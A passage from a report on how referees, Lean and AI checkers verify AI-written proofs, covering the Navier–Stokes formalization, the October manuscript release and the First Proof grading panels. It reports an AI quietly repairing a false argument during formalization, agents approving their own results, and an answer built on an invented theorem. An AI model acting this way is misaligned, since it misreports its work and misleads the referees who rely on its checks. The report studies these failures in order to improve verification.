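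None of this showed that the theorems were wrong. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out at the time that the ten results had not been peer reviewed, and OpenAI's Lean checks could not reveal a missing credit, because they test only whether a statement follows. The critics went on to use the mathematics. According to MathWorld, Kun and Thom strengthened one of the arguments in the group theory proof, and Fournier-Facio built another non-sofic group with additional properties.

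Credit was in dispute again on 8 September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the dispute concerned unpublished research by outside mathematicians, which a literature search would not have found. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that OpenAI included protocols for revising the papers and their citations when it released its 722 manuscripts in October.

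## What formal proofs and AI checkers can take over

A proof in Lean can't rest on a misquoted source. Any theorem it uses must either be proved, in the code or in a library such as Mathlib (the main collection of mathematics written in Lean), or appear openly as an assumption. In Lean, the "Quoted Theorem" that submission 4C attributed to Larry Guth's paper would have been immediately visible as an assumption.

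Mathematicians wanted computer help with checking proofs before AI systems began writing them. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees at *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, but could not certify it as a whole. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

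### What a Lean check establishes

Lean has a small central program, the kernel, that checks every inference against basic rules of logic. People and AI systems usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands such as "use induction" that generate the detailed steps. Nobody has to trust the tactics because, as Jiang and colleagues explain, the kernel checks whatever they generate. A bug in the kernel could still make Lean accept a false proof, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

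Even without a bug, an author can also cheat or forget something. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, and anyone can declare a new axiom. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry". uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, which formalizes a classical theorem about fluid flow, reports only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let one treat equivalent statements as equal, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and treat equivalent objects as equal after grouping them into classes.

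Another trick is to prove a slightly different theorem under the same name. Lean's *Comparator*, a program that judges submitted proofs, guards against this. Such programs need a "challenge file", which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. Jason Rute (2025), who explained this to the Lean community, warned that the challenge file may itself misstate the problem.

A referee can save a lot of time when code fails these tests. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told the Lean community (2026) that he had dismissed an earlier claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem the day it appeared, because the Lean code posted as evidence did not compile, meaning Lean rejected it.

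When the code passes, a person still has to answer three questions:

- Do the definitions in the code mean what mathematicians mean by the same words?
- Does the formal theorem say what the informal one says?
- Does the written paper contain the same proof as the code?

### A statement that compiles and says the wrong thing

Definitions can go wrong because a function in Lean has to return a value for every input. Subtraction of natural numbers returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so Lean accepts 2 − 5 = 0 as a theorem. Mathlib's derivative of a function is 0 wherever the function has no derivative. Lean users know these conventions, but someone who reads such formulas as ordinary mathematics will misread them.

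Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, construct an example from such a convention. Simplified slightly, the text to translate is as follows. Let n be the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers x and y, and let r = 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A translation into Lean compiles like this:

1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. The set of candidates for n is empty.
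2. The code looks for the least element of this set with a function called sInf, which returns 0 for an empty set.
3. The code therefore gives n the value 0 and r the value 1.
4. Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

The text is about a number that doesn't exist, while the code proves a fact about the number 1. A referee can expose the problem by asking for another Lean lemma showing that the set has an element. A similar check works for a theorem's hypotheses. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because no such primes exist, so Lean will accept a proof of it. Asking for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses would reveal that the theorem applies to nothing.

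Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always decide whether the number defined by a text of this kind exists, even if the algorithm could solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. They conclude that no AI translator can be faithful on every text, but this does not show how often a translator fails on actual papers. A referee also has only one paper to deal with, and its author should already have shown that the objects it defines exist.

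### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-documented test of all three questions is the solution to the Navier–Stokes prize problem that OpenAI released on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that smooth motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. In its example, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without bound within a finite time although its energy stays finite.

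OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the accompanying collection of code, contains two theorems, both for every positive viscosity:

| Version | Where the fluid is | What the theorem asserts |
|---|---|---|
| C | All of three-dimensional space | For some smooth starting motion and force, no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts for all time |
| D | A box whose opposite faces are joined | For some smooth starting motion and force that repeat periodically, no smooth solution lasts for all time |

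*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who mention the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without a force. A referee who wrote down the exact claim first would see that OpenAI's theorems leave those versions open. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it. The code is strong evidence for the two formal theorems, because people outside the company repeated the check. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the community ran the hundreds of thousands of lines through checkers they built themselves, and that the proof passed. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) mentions one such rebuild of the code, reported on 17 September, which included an audit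 of the axioms but did not check a corollary.

Anders Hansen's team asked whether this evidence extends to the 166-page paper. On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues published details of two places where it does not.

The first is Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. An operator N takes the derivative of a function in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses this. The lemma says how smooth a function F has to be to control the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m:

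- Written paper: a bound on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 is enough.
- Lean code: the bound uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

Counting powers shows why the paper's four extra derivatives are enough, provided that its earlier bound on N⁻¹ is right. If F is split into waves, each with a frequency k, control of m + 4 derivatives makes the wave at frequency k no larger than a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m + 4). Applying N⁻¹ can multiply it by about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by about (1 + |k|)^m, which leaves (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions the number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³ = r⁻², which is finite. The Lean code uses a different sum, with fourth powers, that requires a fifth extra derivative, so its estimate is weaker than the printed one. The code proves the final theorem without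 using the printed estimate and therefore doesn't check it.

The other mismatch is more fundamental because the method changes too. Inequality 10.19 is part of an argument that two solutions of the same equations must be identical. It limits the effect of pressure on w, the difference between the two velocities, in a region of size R. The paper's bound involves only B, which measures the size of w in that region. The Lean bound also involves A, which measures how steeply w changes. Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare.

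A appears because the code avoids a published theorem that the paper cites about Riesz transforms, the operators that express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The code instead uses a simpler fact about these operators, which requires controlling one more derivative. The Lean check therefore did not test whether the paper quotes and applies the theorem correctly, and a referee still has to consult the cited source.

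Such differences are likely whenever an AI system has to produce code that Lean accepts, because the system revises the code until it passes, and nothing in this procedure rewards it for keeping to the paper. It may even repair a false argument, as Bastounis and colleagues showed with the easy theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the successful check as confirmation of the original argument would have approved a false proof.

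Hansen's team found nothing like this in the Navier–Stokes paper. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the paper is correct. Their two examples show that OpenAI was too generous in calling the code a formalization of the paper's results. They describe the comparison by hand as delicate and very time-consuming, so how common the mismatches are remains unknown from these examples.

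According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal because the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, which would explain both mismatches. It would also mean that Lean has checked one proof and the other still needs a referee. Buzzard, who spoke at a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society on 29 October, said the AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

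Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (September 2026) believed that the proof was technically correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans". Independent review of the paper was still incomplete when *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* appeared that month, and according to Hindustan Times, mathematicians had been trying to follow the argument since its release. The theorem is therefore widely accepted because of the code, but the status of the paper remains open.

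An author can prevent this confusion with one sentence. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (November 2026), a paper on a related equation, has a Lean proof of its main theorem. Its supplement includes a warning that the formal proof follows the written one at some steps and differs at others.

### How much of the October release Lean covers

OpenAI had formalized about 300 main results from its October release when Melissa Lee wrote about it for ACS. That is 42% of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the first withdrawals, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives the same percentage. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third, which may have been the share on the day of the release, since OpenAI kept adding formal proofs afterwards.

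Referees have only prose proofs for the remaining results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results could contain issues. A week before the release, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI labs to supply formal proofs whenever possible. OpenAI consulted the group, but the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

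On 10 October, four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that even for the formalized results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Specialists may have compared some of them since then.

Comparing the formal statement with the paper's claim can be quick. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for a rigged statement. Somebody outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check. The comparison takes longer when a result needs new definitions, because the referee must read those too.

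A list of the formal statements to check also helps referees. For OpenAI's ten results of August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that names twelve formal theorems and gives each one's location in the code and the axioms it uses. A referee therefore has twelve statements to compare instead of 249 pages to read. The file lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI systems did the reviewing. According to OpenAI, the model that found the proofs also formalized them. A model that misunderstands a problem may put the same misunderstanding into both the paper and the code, which will then agree with each other.

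AI formalization improved quickly during 2026. In September Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with about 13 million lines of code, in 11 days. By 9 November its researchers said the same work took 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Quanta Magazine reports that experts were satisfied with both projects.

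These successes are encouraging about the quality of the code, but less so about new results, because the projects formalized theorems that specialists have stated and used for years. A mistake in the formal statement of such a theorem would be easier to notice. For a newly solved problem, fewer people know exactly what the statement should say.

### AI systems as readers of ordinary proofs

A referee can also give a prose proof to an AI system and ask it to find mistakes. The AI checker can miss an error or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure can hide either fault. Testing for both requires proofs that mathematicians have found to be wrong, to measure misses, and proofs they have found to be right, to measure false alarms.

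The largest comparison on research questions comes from Feng and colleagues' study of 700 Erdős problems, in which mathematicians found flaws in 137 of the answers that the AI verifier had approved. The verifier therefore missed at least about 22% of the flawed answers. That minimum assumes that all 488 answers it rejected were flawed, which gives 137 misses out of 625. If some of the rejected answers were correct, it missed a larger share. The rate of false alarms is unknown because the mathematicians graded only the approved answers. The study dates from January 2026, and newer checkers may do better.

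First Proof's refereed solutions make a cleaner test, but a small one. The set built from its second batch contains 16 proofs, 13 wrong and three correct. Even a checker that judged all 16 correctly could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, miss one wrong proof in five or reject more than half of all correct proofs. A useful estimate of how often a checker rejects correct proofs would need many more proofs that specialists have certified as correct.

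AI checkers have also failed at comparing formal statements with the originals. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. All the code had passed Lean, but Lean can't detect whether a translation is faithful, and Meta relied on AI systems for most of that checking. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy went through that book and could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. This is one reader's verdict on one book, but Quanta Magazine also describes the project as "riddled with errors".

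Hansen's team got better results when it asked GPT-6 Astra the narrower question of whether Lemma 8.6 and inequality 10.19 matched the Lean code. The model took just over three minutes for each and identified the fifth derivative, the change of method, and the relevant pages and files. But the researchers had told it where to look and that they were concerned about a mismatch, so the two answers don't show how often it would find a mismatch unaided or report one that isn't there. The answers were useful because anyone could compare them with the paper and the code.

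Lee had a different experience with GPT-5.6 Sol. When she asked about the October release, its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. Her article in ACS doesn't name the result or give a false step found by the model, so readers can't check the claim. It is also unclear how the model responds to correct proofs of famous problems. A system trained on text in which such problems are unsolved and most claimed solutions are wrong may well object to any claimed solution, even a correct one.

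Such an alarm can be very weak evidence that a proof is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model calls 90% of wrong proofs of famous problems hallucinations, and 80% of correct ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds that the proof is wrong by 90/80, or 1.125, so a referee who thought the proof had a 50% chance of being wrong would move to 53%. Lee's anecdote therefore doesn't settle whether the result is correct, and praise from the model wouldn't have settled it either.

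If each AI check misses one error in five, and the misses are independent, three checks will all miss a given error only once in 125 times. But if the checkers tend to miss the same errors, all three can miss an error as often as one does. The supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* records a "hostile audit" and a fresh reconstruction of the proof, both by AI. It notes that both came from the same model family and states that they don't amount to external human review.

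Instructions can make an AI checker more demanding. The TauCetiProject instructs its AI reviewers of Lean code to look for misformalizations and empty statements. A stricter checker will probably find more real errors but also raise more false alarms. This is worthwhile if each objection identifies a specific step that a mathematician can test quickly, as Castillo-Ramirez did with published papers. An approval gives the mathematician no such step to test. Jiang and colleagues also stress that a model's critique in prose is less authoritative than a proof assistant's check.

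### Who should check what

The evidence supports giving machines the jobs whose results a person can verify or repeat:

| Job | What a machine can do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Check each inference in a formal proof | Run Lean's kernel, and a second kernel for an important result | Repeat the check outside the group that produced the proof |
| Find unproved steps and added axioms | List everything the theorem assumes | Read the list |
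| Confirm that the code proves the agreed theorem | Compare it with a challenge file | Write or approve that file |
| Judge the definitions and the formal statement | Suggest extreme cases and look for empty hypotheses | Compare every line with the intended problem |
| Compare the paper with the code | List the places where they differ | Confirm the differences and referee the paper's own argument |
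| Check a proof that exists only in prose | List specific objections | Test the objections, then read the whole proof |

Two people may have to share the fourth job, because a specialist in fluid flow may not know that a derivative in Lean can be 0 by convention, and a Lean expert may not know which conditions the problem requires. It is safest if they write the formal statement before anyone sees the proof, so that nobody can adjust the statement to fit what the AI system proved.

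How much of a paper a referee has to read depends on how readers will use it. A reader who needs only to know that a lemma is true can rely on a formal proof once a specialist has approved the formal statement. If readers want to reuse the method or an intermediate estimate, a referee needs to check the paper itself. A report on a paper that comes with Lean code should therefore judge the formal theorem and the written argument separately.

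## Running a grading panel: referees, scales and blinding

When a panel grades dozens of proofs, the published totals depend on who the referees are, what they know about each proof and where the pass mark is set. First Proof's second batch, in June 2026, and its third, in October, are the best-documented examples. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves, giving each one 24 hours to attempt ten problems without human help. Then 30 specialists met for two days to grade the answers.

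Anyone could post answers to the first batch, and mathematicians discussed them informally online. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some of those answers nearly impossible to vet. The second batch was formally graded, but Mohammed Abouzaid named the same difficulty as one of its main findings.

### Who referees

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues asked each problem's authors to suggest specialists who could grade the answers. After several rounds of invitations, they had three referees for each problem. This is a quick way to find competent readers, because an author usually knows who can follow an argument about the problem. But the author may suggest people with similar training, who all expect the same route to the answer. An organiser could reduce this risk by adding a referee from a neighbouring field whom the author had not suggested.

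At least one author seems to have refereed answers to his own problem, since the reviewer who complained that submission 2B ignored his paper was evidently Richard Schwartz. He could easily recognise his own ideas, but he also had a personal interest in being credited. That interest could have only a limited effect on the result, because the rules did not allow a correct proof to fail for poor citations alone.

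Money can also create a conflict of interest. First Proof asked the companies whose systems it considered testing for unrestricted donations, which pay for writing the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for each referee. The donations don't pay the editors. Problem contributors also had to confirm that they would do no paid work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Hiding from referees whose proof they are reading is important because some of their funding comes from companies with a stake in the results.

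The referee and the author should also be different, even when both are AI systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes an experiment with Ansatz, a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which AI agents judged 831 of their own intermediate results and rejected 3. A fresh AI verifier then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, and one of the seven problems that the agents had counted as solved no longer counted. The researchers didn't choose the 206 at random, and the second verdicts also came from a model, so these figures are not error rates. But a rise in rejections from 0.4% to about 10% is a good reason to distrust a system's approval of its own work.

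### How many referees per proof

Each submission in the second batch went to two or three referees. The editors assigned more referees to proofs that looked intricate, relying partly on quick opinions from the problem authors. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists 100 recommendations for the 39 submissions, and referees judged between three and four proofs each on average.

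If each referee worked eight hours a day at the two-day meeting, each recommendation took an average of about five hours, and each proof took 12 hours of specialist time. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that one referee needs eight to ten hours to check an average journal paper. Five hours may have been enough, because submissions were limited to 12 pages and referees had to learn the background to each problem only once. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro averaged less than 40 minutes per answer on the nine answers whose times First Proof recorded. A panel is therefore likely to run out of specialist time well before it runs out of proofs to grade.

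A computer can save some of that time by marking part of the work. In the benchmark from IMProofBench, the project behind the ProofCouncil harness, experts grade a proof for each problem, but the problems also come with smaller questions that have a final answer. Marking those by computer takes almost no effort. The marks can't replace the experts' verdict, because a system may get every small answer right and still leave a gap in the proof.

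A second referee is expensive but can make an acceptance much more reliable. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and that each referee accepts 95% of correct proofs and 15% of wrong ones. These rates are illustrative, since First Proof's results don't reveal the real ones. A single referee accepts 285 correct proofs and 105 wrong ones, so only 285/390, or 73%, of the accepted proofs are correct. If referees err independently, other rules give these results:

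| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One referee accepts | 285 | 105 | 73% |
| Two referees both accept | 271 | 16 | about 95% |
| At least two of three accept | 298 | 43 | 88% |
| All three accept | 257 | 2 | 99% |

If two referees must both accept a proof, the number of wrong proofs accepted falls from 105 to 16, because 15% of 15% is 2.25%. The number of correct proofs rejected rises from 15 to 29. A majority vote of three referees rejects very few correct proofs but accepts more wrong ones than a unanimous pair. An organiser who wants a list of results that others can build on should therefore require unanimity, while one looking for promising proofs to repair might prefer a majority vote.

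However, the referees' mistakes are probably not independent. The referees of a problem work in the same field, may know the same human solution and read the same fluent text, so if one misses an error, the next is more likely to miss it too. Suppose that 70 of the 700 wrong proofs contain an error so well hidden that every referee misses it, and that each referee also accepts 35 of the other 630, which keeps the total at 105. Requiring two referees to accept then lets through about 72 wrong proofs instead of 16, and 79% of accepted proofs are correct, only six percentage points more than with one referee.

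Referees with different expertise are less likely to miss the same errors. But if they divide a proof between them, each part still depends on one person's judgement.

### What the referees may see

The second batch's published method doesn't specify when referees could see the human solution, but some clearly knew it. One wrote that submission 4A had some of the ideas in the author's solution "but not the most novel idea". Another described 6C as the human argument "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

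A referee who has the human solution knows the right answer and where the difficulty lies. But the referee may also credit a similar submission for steps that appear only in the human version, or unfairly distrust one that takes another route. Such distrust evidently didn't arise with 5A, whose new method all three referees praised. Human solutions can also be wrong, and in the second batch some authors revised theirs after an expert had checked them.

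A panel could ask each referee to write down a provisional verdict, then read the human solution and record any change. This takes longer, but the organisers would learn how often referees find an error only after reading the solution. They would also get some idea of how reliable the same referees would be on an open problem, where they would have no solution to consult.

The referees did not know which system had written which proof. Abouzaid and colleagues gave the submissions random animal names, such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot, and only the editors knew which system each name stood for. First Proof published the reports without naming the referees, although readers could work out who wrote one of the reports.

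Giving the systems animal names doesn't fully blind the referees. Three of the four systems were built mainly on the same OpenAI model, and some of their answers were very similar. One referee referred to their own review of "another, similar, AI solution", and others ranked the answers by how well they were written. A referee who reads several answers to one problem can become a better judge of the later ones, but may also be too kind to a mediocre proof that comes after two terrible ones. Giving each referee the answers in a different order would spread these effects more evenly.

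The referees also knew that an AI system had written every submission, so the results can't show whether they were stricter or more forgiving than they would have been with a human author. To find out, organisers could include a human-written proof that the referees had not seen and give it its own animal name. They could also include proofs with known errors to estimate how often referees accept a wrong proof.

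### Discussion among referees

In the second batch, referees could ask one another mathematical questions for clarification but had to make their own judgements. A colleague can save a referee hours by explaining an unfamiliar lemma, but can also pass on a mistaken belief that the lemma is correct. The referees went beyond clarification at least once, when they debated the rating of submission 8A.

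On 38 of the 39 submissions, all the referees' recommendations fell on the same side of the line between pass and fail. They agreed much more often than independent referees would at the illustrative rates above. At those rates, two independent referees would disagree on 9.5% of correct proofs and 25.5% of wrong ones, or about 21% overall. That is about eight of the 39 submissions, even without a third referee.

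The difference may mean that First Proof's referees were much more accurate than the ones in the example, which is plausible because many of the rejected submissions were obviously bad. They may also, or instead, have influenced one another or relied on the same human solution. The agreement rate can't show whether referees were accurate or made the same mistakes. Organisers would have better evidence if they collected a written verdict from each referee before any discussion, then published these beside the final verdicts.

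### Four ratings and a pass mark

Referees in the second batch chose one of four ratings:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors that somebody can readily correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy is plausible, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two counted as a pass, so the most important boundary was between minor and major revisions. When some referees asked the editors to clarify it, the editors said that revisions to fix an error or gap were minor if the referee was so confident a mathematician with the right knowledge could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction.

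The test works well in the clearer cases. A reviewer of 2B found one step unclear, but it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, so no second review was necessary. A reviewer of 10A thought the approach was correct but that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite the proof. That much rewriting can introduce new errors, so somebody would have to check the result. Between such cases, the test depends on the referee's confidence, and a referee who knows the field well may see an obvious way to repair a step that another considers a gap.

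A proof can pass in this system even if the submitted text is incomplete or incorrect. Of the 100 recommendations, 28 were for minor revisions. In 17 of these, the referee considered the mathematics correct but the citations inadequate or wrong. In the other 11, the referee had found a mathematical error or gap that needed correcting. Both groups received the same rating, although the difference matters to a reader who wants to use the theorem.

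The lowest rating also covers very different submissions. On Larry Guth's problem, referees rejected both ProofCouncil's openly incomplete answer and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer, which relied on an invented theorem. They also rejected two openly incomplete answers to the problem on random differential equations. These ratings were accurate, since none of the four answers proved the result. But systems received no credit for admitting failure, even though doing so saves the referee from searching for the gap.

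### Who decides, and who passed

After the referees finished, the editors read the reports and chose a single verdict for each submission. They knew which system had written it, so this step was not blind. The lack of blinding probably had little effect on the totals, because the referees had agreed on pass or fail in all but one case. The editors published the reports and their own reasoning, so anyone can check for favouritism.

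The results and the cost of running each system were as follows:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 | $9,116 |

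The cost for Momus is estimated from list prices, and none of the figures include the referees' time. If only flawless proofs had counted, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have tied for the top score, with two out of ten each.

ProofCouncil's row adds up to nine because ProofCouncil submitted no answer to Problem 6, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy's question about lattices. The harness called its main model through OpenAI's API, which kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry.

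Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Six of ProofCouncil's proofs passed, and the seventh would be its missing answer to Problem 6, which Abouzaid and colleagues thought might well have been essentially flawless. ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem, and both of the other systems that used OpenAI's model received the top rating from all their referees on Problem 6. The estimate is reasonable, but no referee saw a proof from ProofCouncil for that problem. A results table should give six passes and one blank, and explain the fault in a note.

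First Proof reports that ProofCouncil solved two more problems in the third batch, reaching nine. This increase is measured from the higher number, seven, and would be three if measured from the six proofs that passed.

The ProofCouncil harness passed one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and cost 27 times as much. About 61% of its spending went on three problems it failed, including $951 on Guth's problem. The UCLA harness cost even more than ProofCouncil and passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

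### Separate scores and negative marks

For the third batch, 30 referees met on 8 and 9 October at Carnegie Mellon University. They again graded anonymized proofs, but they now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and could now give a wrong answer a negative mark.

If referees score correctness and exposition separately, they don't have to give a correct proof the same rating as one with a small mathematical error. Separate scores also show how little a correct proof may help its reader. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, but First Proof reports that about a third of ProofCouncil's responses had a negative average score for exposition.

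*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports a correctness score from −1 to 1, with a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. If the score is a plain average of the referees' marks, one referee among three can block a proof by giving −1, since marks of 1, 1 and −1 average 0.33. This is sensible, because a referee who finds a fatal error is usually right even if two others missed it. A milder doubt from one referee would not block the proof if the other two gave it 1, since marks of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67.

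Negative marks are meant to encourage a system to leave a problem blank when it can't solve it. In the simplest version, a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. If a system has a probability p of being right, its expected mark for submitting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

The expected mark for submitting a proof is positive only if the proof has more than a 50% chance of being right. At 70% the expected mark is +0.4, and at 30% it is −0.4. With no penalty for wrong proofs, it would be positive at any chance above zero. Organisers with few referees could raise the threshold by making the penalty heavier. If a wrong proof lost 3 marks, the threshold would be 75%.

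Only one of the five systems left problems blank. It was Siege, a harness from Anthropic, which submitted nothing for five of the ten. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and their base models. The last column below applies the simple marks of 1, 0 and −1 to the results, for illustration, so it doesn't show the official scores:

| System | Base model | Correct | Blank | Illustrative score |
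|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

MerLean has more correct proofs than Siege but a lower score, because it also submitted six that were not correct, while Siege submitted two. Siege may be more useful to a mathematician who has to check every answer, since three of its five submissions were correct. MerLean is more useful if there are plenty of referees and the aim is to solve as many problems as possible.

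The incentive to leave a problem blank may still be weak, because press releases and headlines report the number of correct answers. Suppose a system has a 90% chance on each of six problems and a 20% chance on each of the other four. If it submits only the six, its expected score is 4.8, with 5.4 correct proofs on average. If it submits all ten, its expected score falls to 2.4, but the average number of correct proofs rises to 6.2. A company that wants a good headline would submit all ten, adding an average of 0.8 correct proofs but also giving the referees 3.2 more wrong ones. Publishing the number of wrong submissions beside the number of correct ones would weaken the incentive to do this.

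The penalty also works only if a system can estimate its chances of being correct. Humanize answered every problem, but none of its proofs was correct. Either it was poor at judging its own proofs, or its developers had not adapted it to the new marking scheme.

Running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36. The ProofCouncil harness cost $1,888 and solved two more problems, so each extra solution cost over $900. Humanize cost about $2,000 and solved none. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

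### Why the two batches do not add up

ProofCouncil passed six problems in June and solved nine in October, but "15 out of 20" would be a misleading summary. Both the test and the system changed between the two:

| Feature | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|
| Human proofs | At most 8 pages | At most 12 pages |
| Verdict | One of four ratings | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
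| Counts as solved | Flawless or minor revisions | Correctness score of at least 0.5 |
| Wrong answer | Same as a blank in the count of passes | Can lose marks, while a blank scores 0 |
| ProofCouncil's main model | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-6 Astra and its Pro version |

A proof with a small, repairable error passed under the June rules, but in October it could fail if the referees took off enough marks for the error. The problems were also different, and nobody has run the June systems on the October problems under the October rules. The rise from six to nine probably reflects better models, since each new base model replaced an older one from the same company, but we can't tell from the two totals how much of the rise is due to them.

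Ten problems are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the problems were a random sample from a large collection of similar ones, nine correct answers out of ten would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. Seven out of ten would be compatible with a rate from about 35% to 93%. Systems tested in the same batch face the same problems and the same pool of referees, so comparing them is fairer than comparing systems from different batches.

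Totals that did not come from a panel should also be kept separate. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports ten passes for Ansatz on the second batch's problems and nine full solutions on the third's. Ansatz ran on the second batch without web access in September, three months after First Proof published the solutions. An AI verifier accepted nine of the ten proofs, and the tenth pass was for a partial result on the problem about weighted coins. For the third batch, a second language model compared the results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. The researchers distinguish these outcomes from expert validation. A table that ranked Ansatz's ten passes above ProofCouncil's six would compare AI assessments with referees' judgments.

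First Proof plans its fourth batch for the first half of January 2027. It will test open-weight systems, whose models anyone can download, separately from the others to learn how they fail.

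## When referees disagree or a verdict is reversed

Two referees can disagree about the mathematics in an AI-written proof, or they can agree about every step and still give different verdicts because they have different standards. More work on the proof can settle a dispute about the mathematics, but referees need a rule to settle one about standards.

| Question in dispute | What would settle it |
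|---|---|
| Is a step false? | A counterexample, or a proof of the step |
| Does the text justify a step that is probably true? | An exact reference, or a proof that the referees can read |
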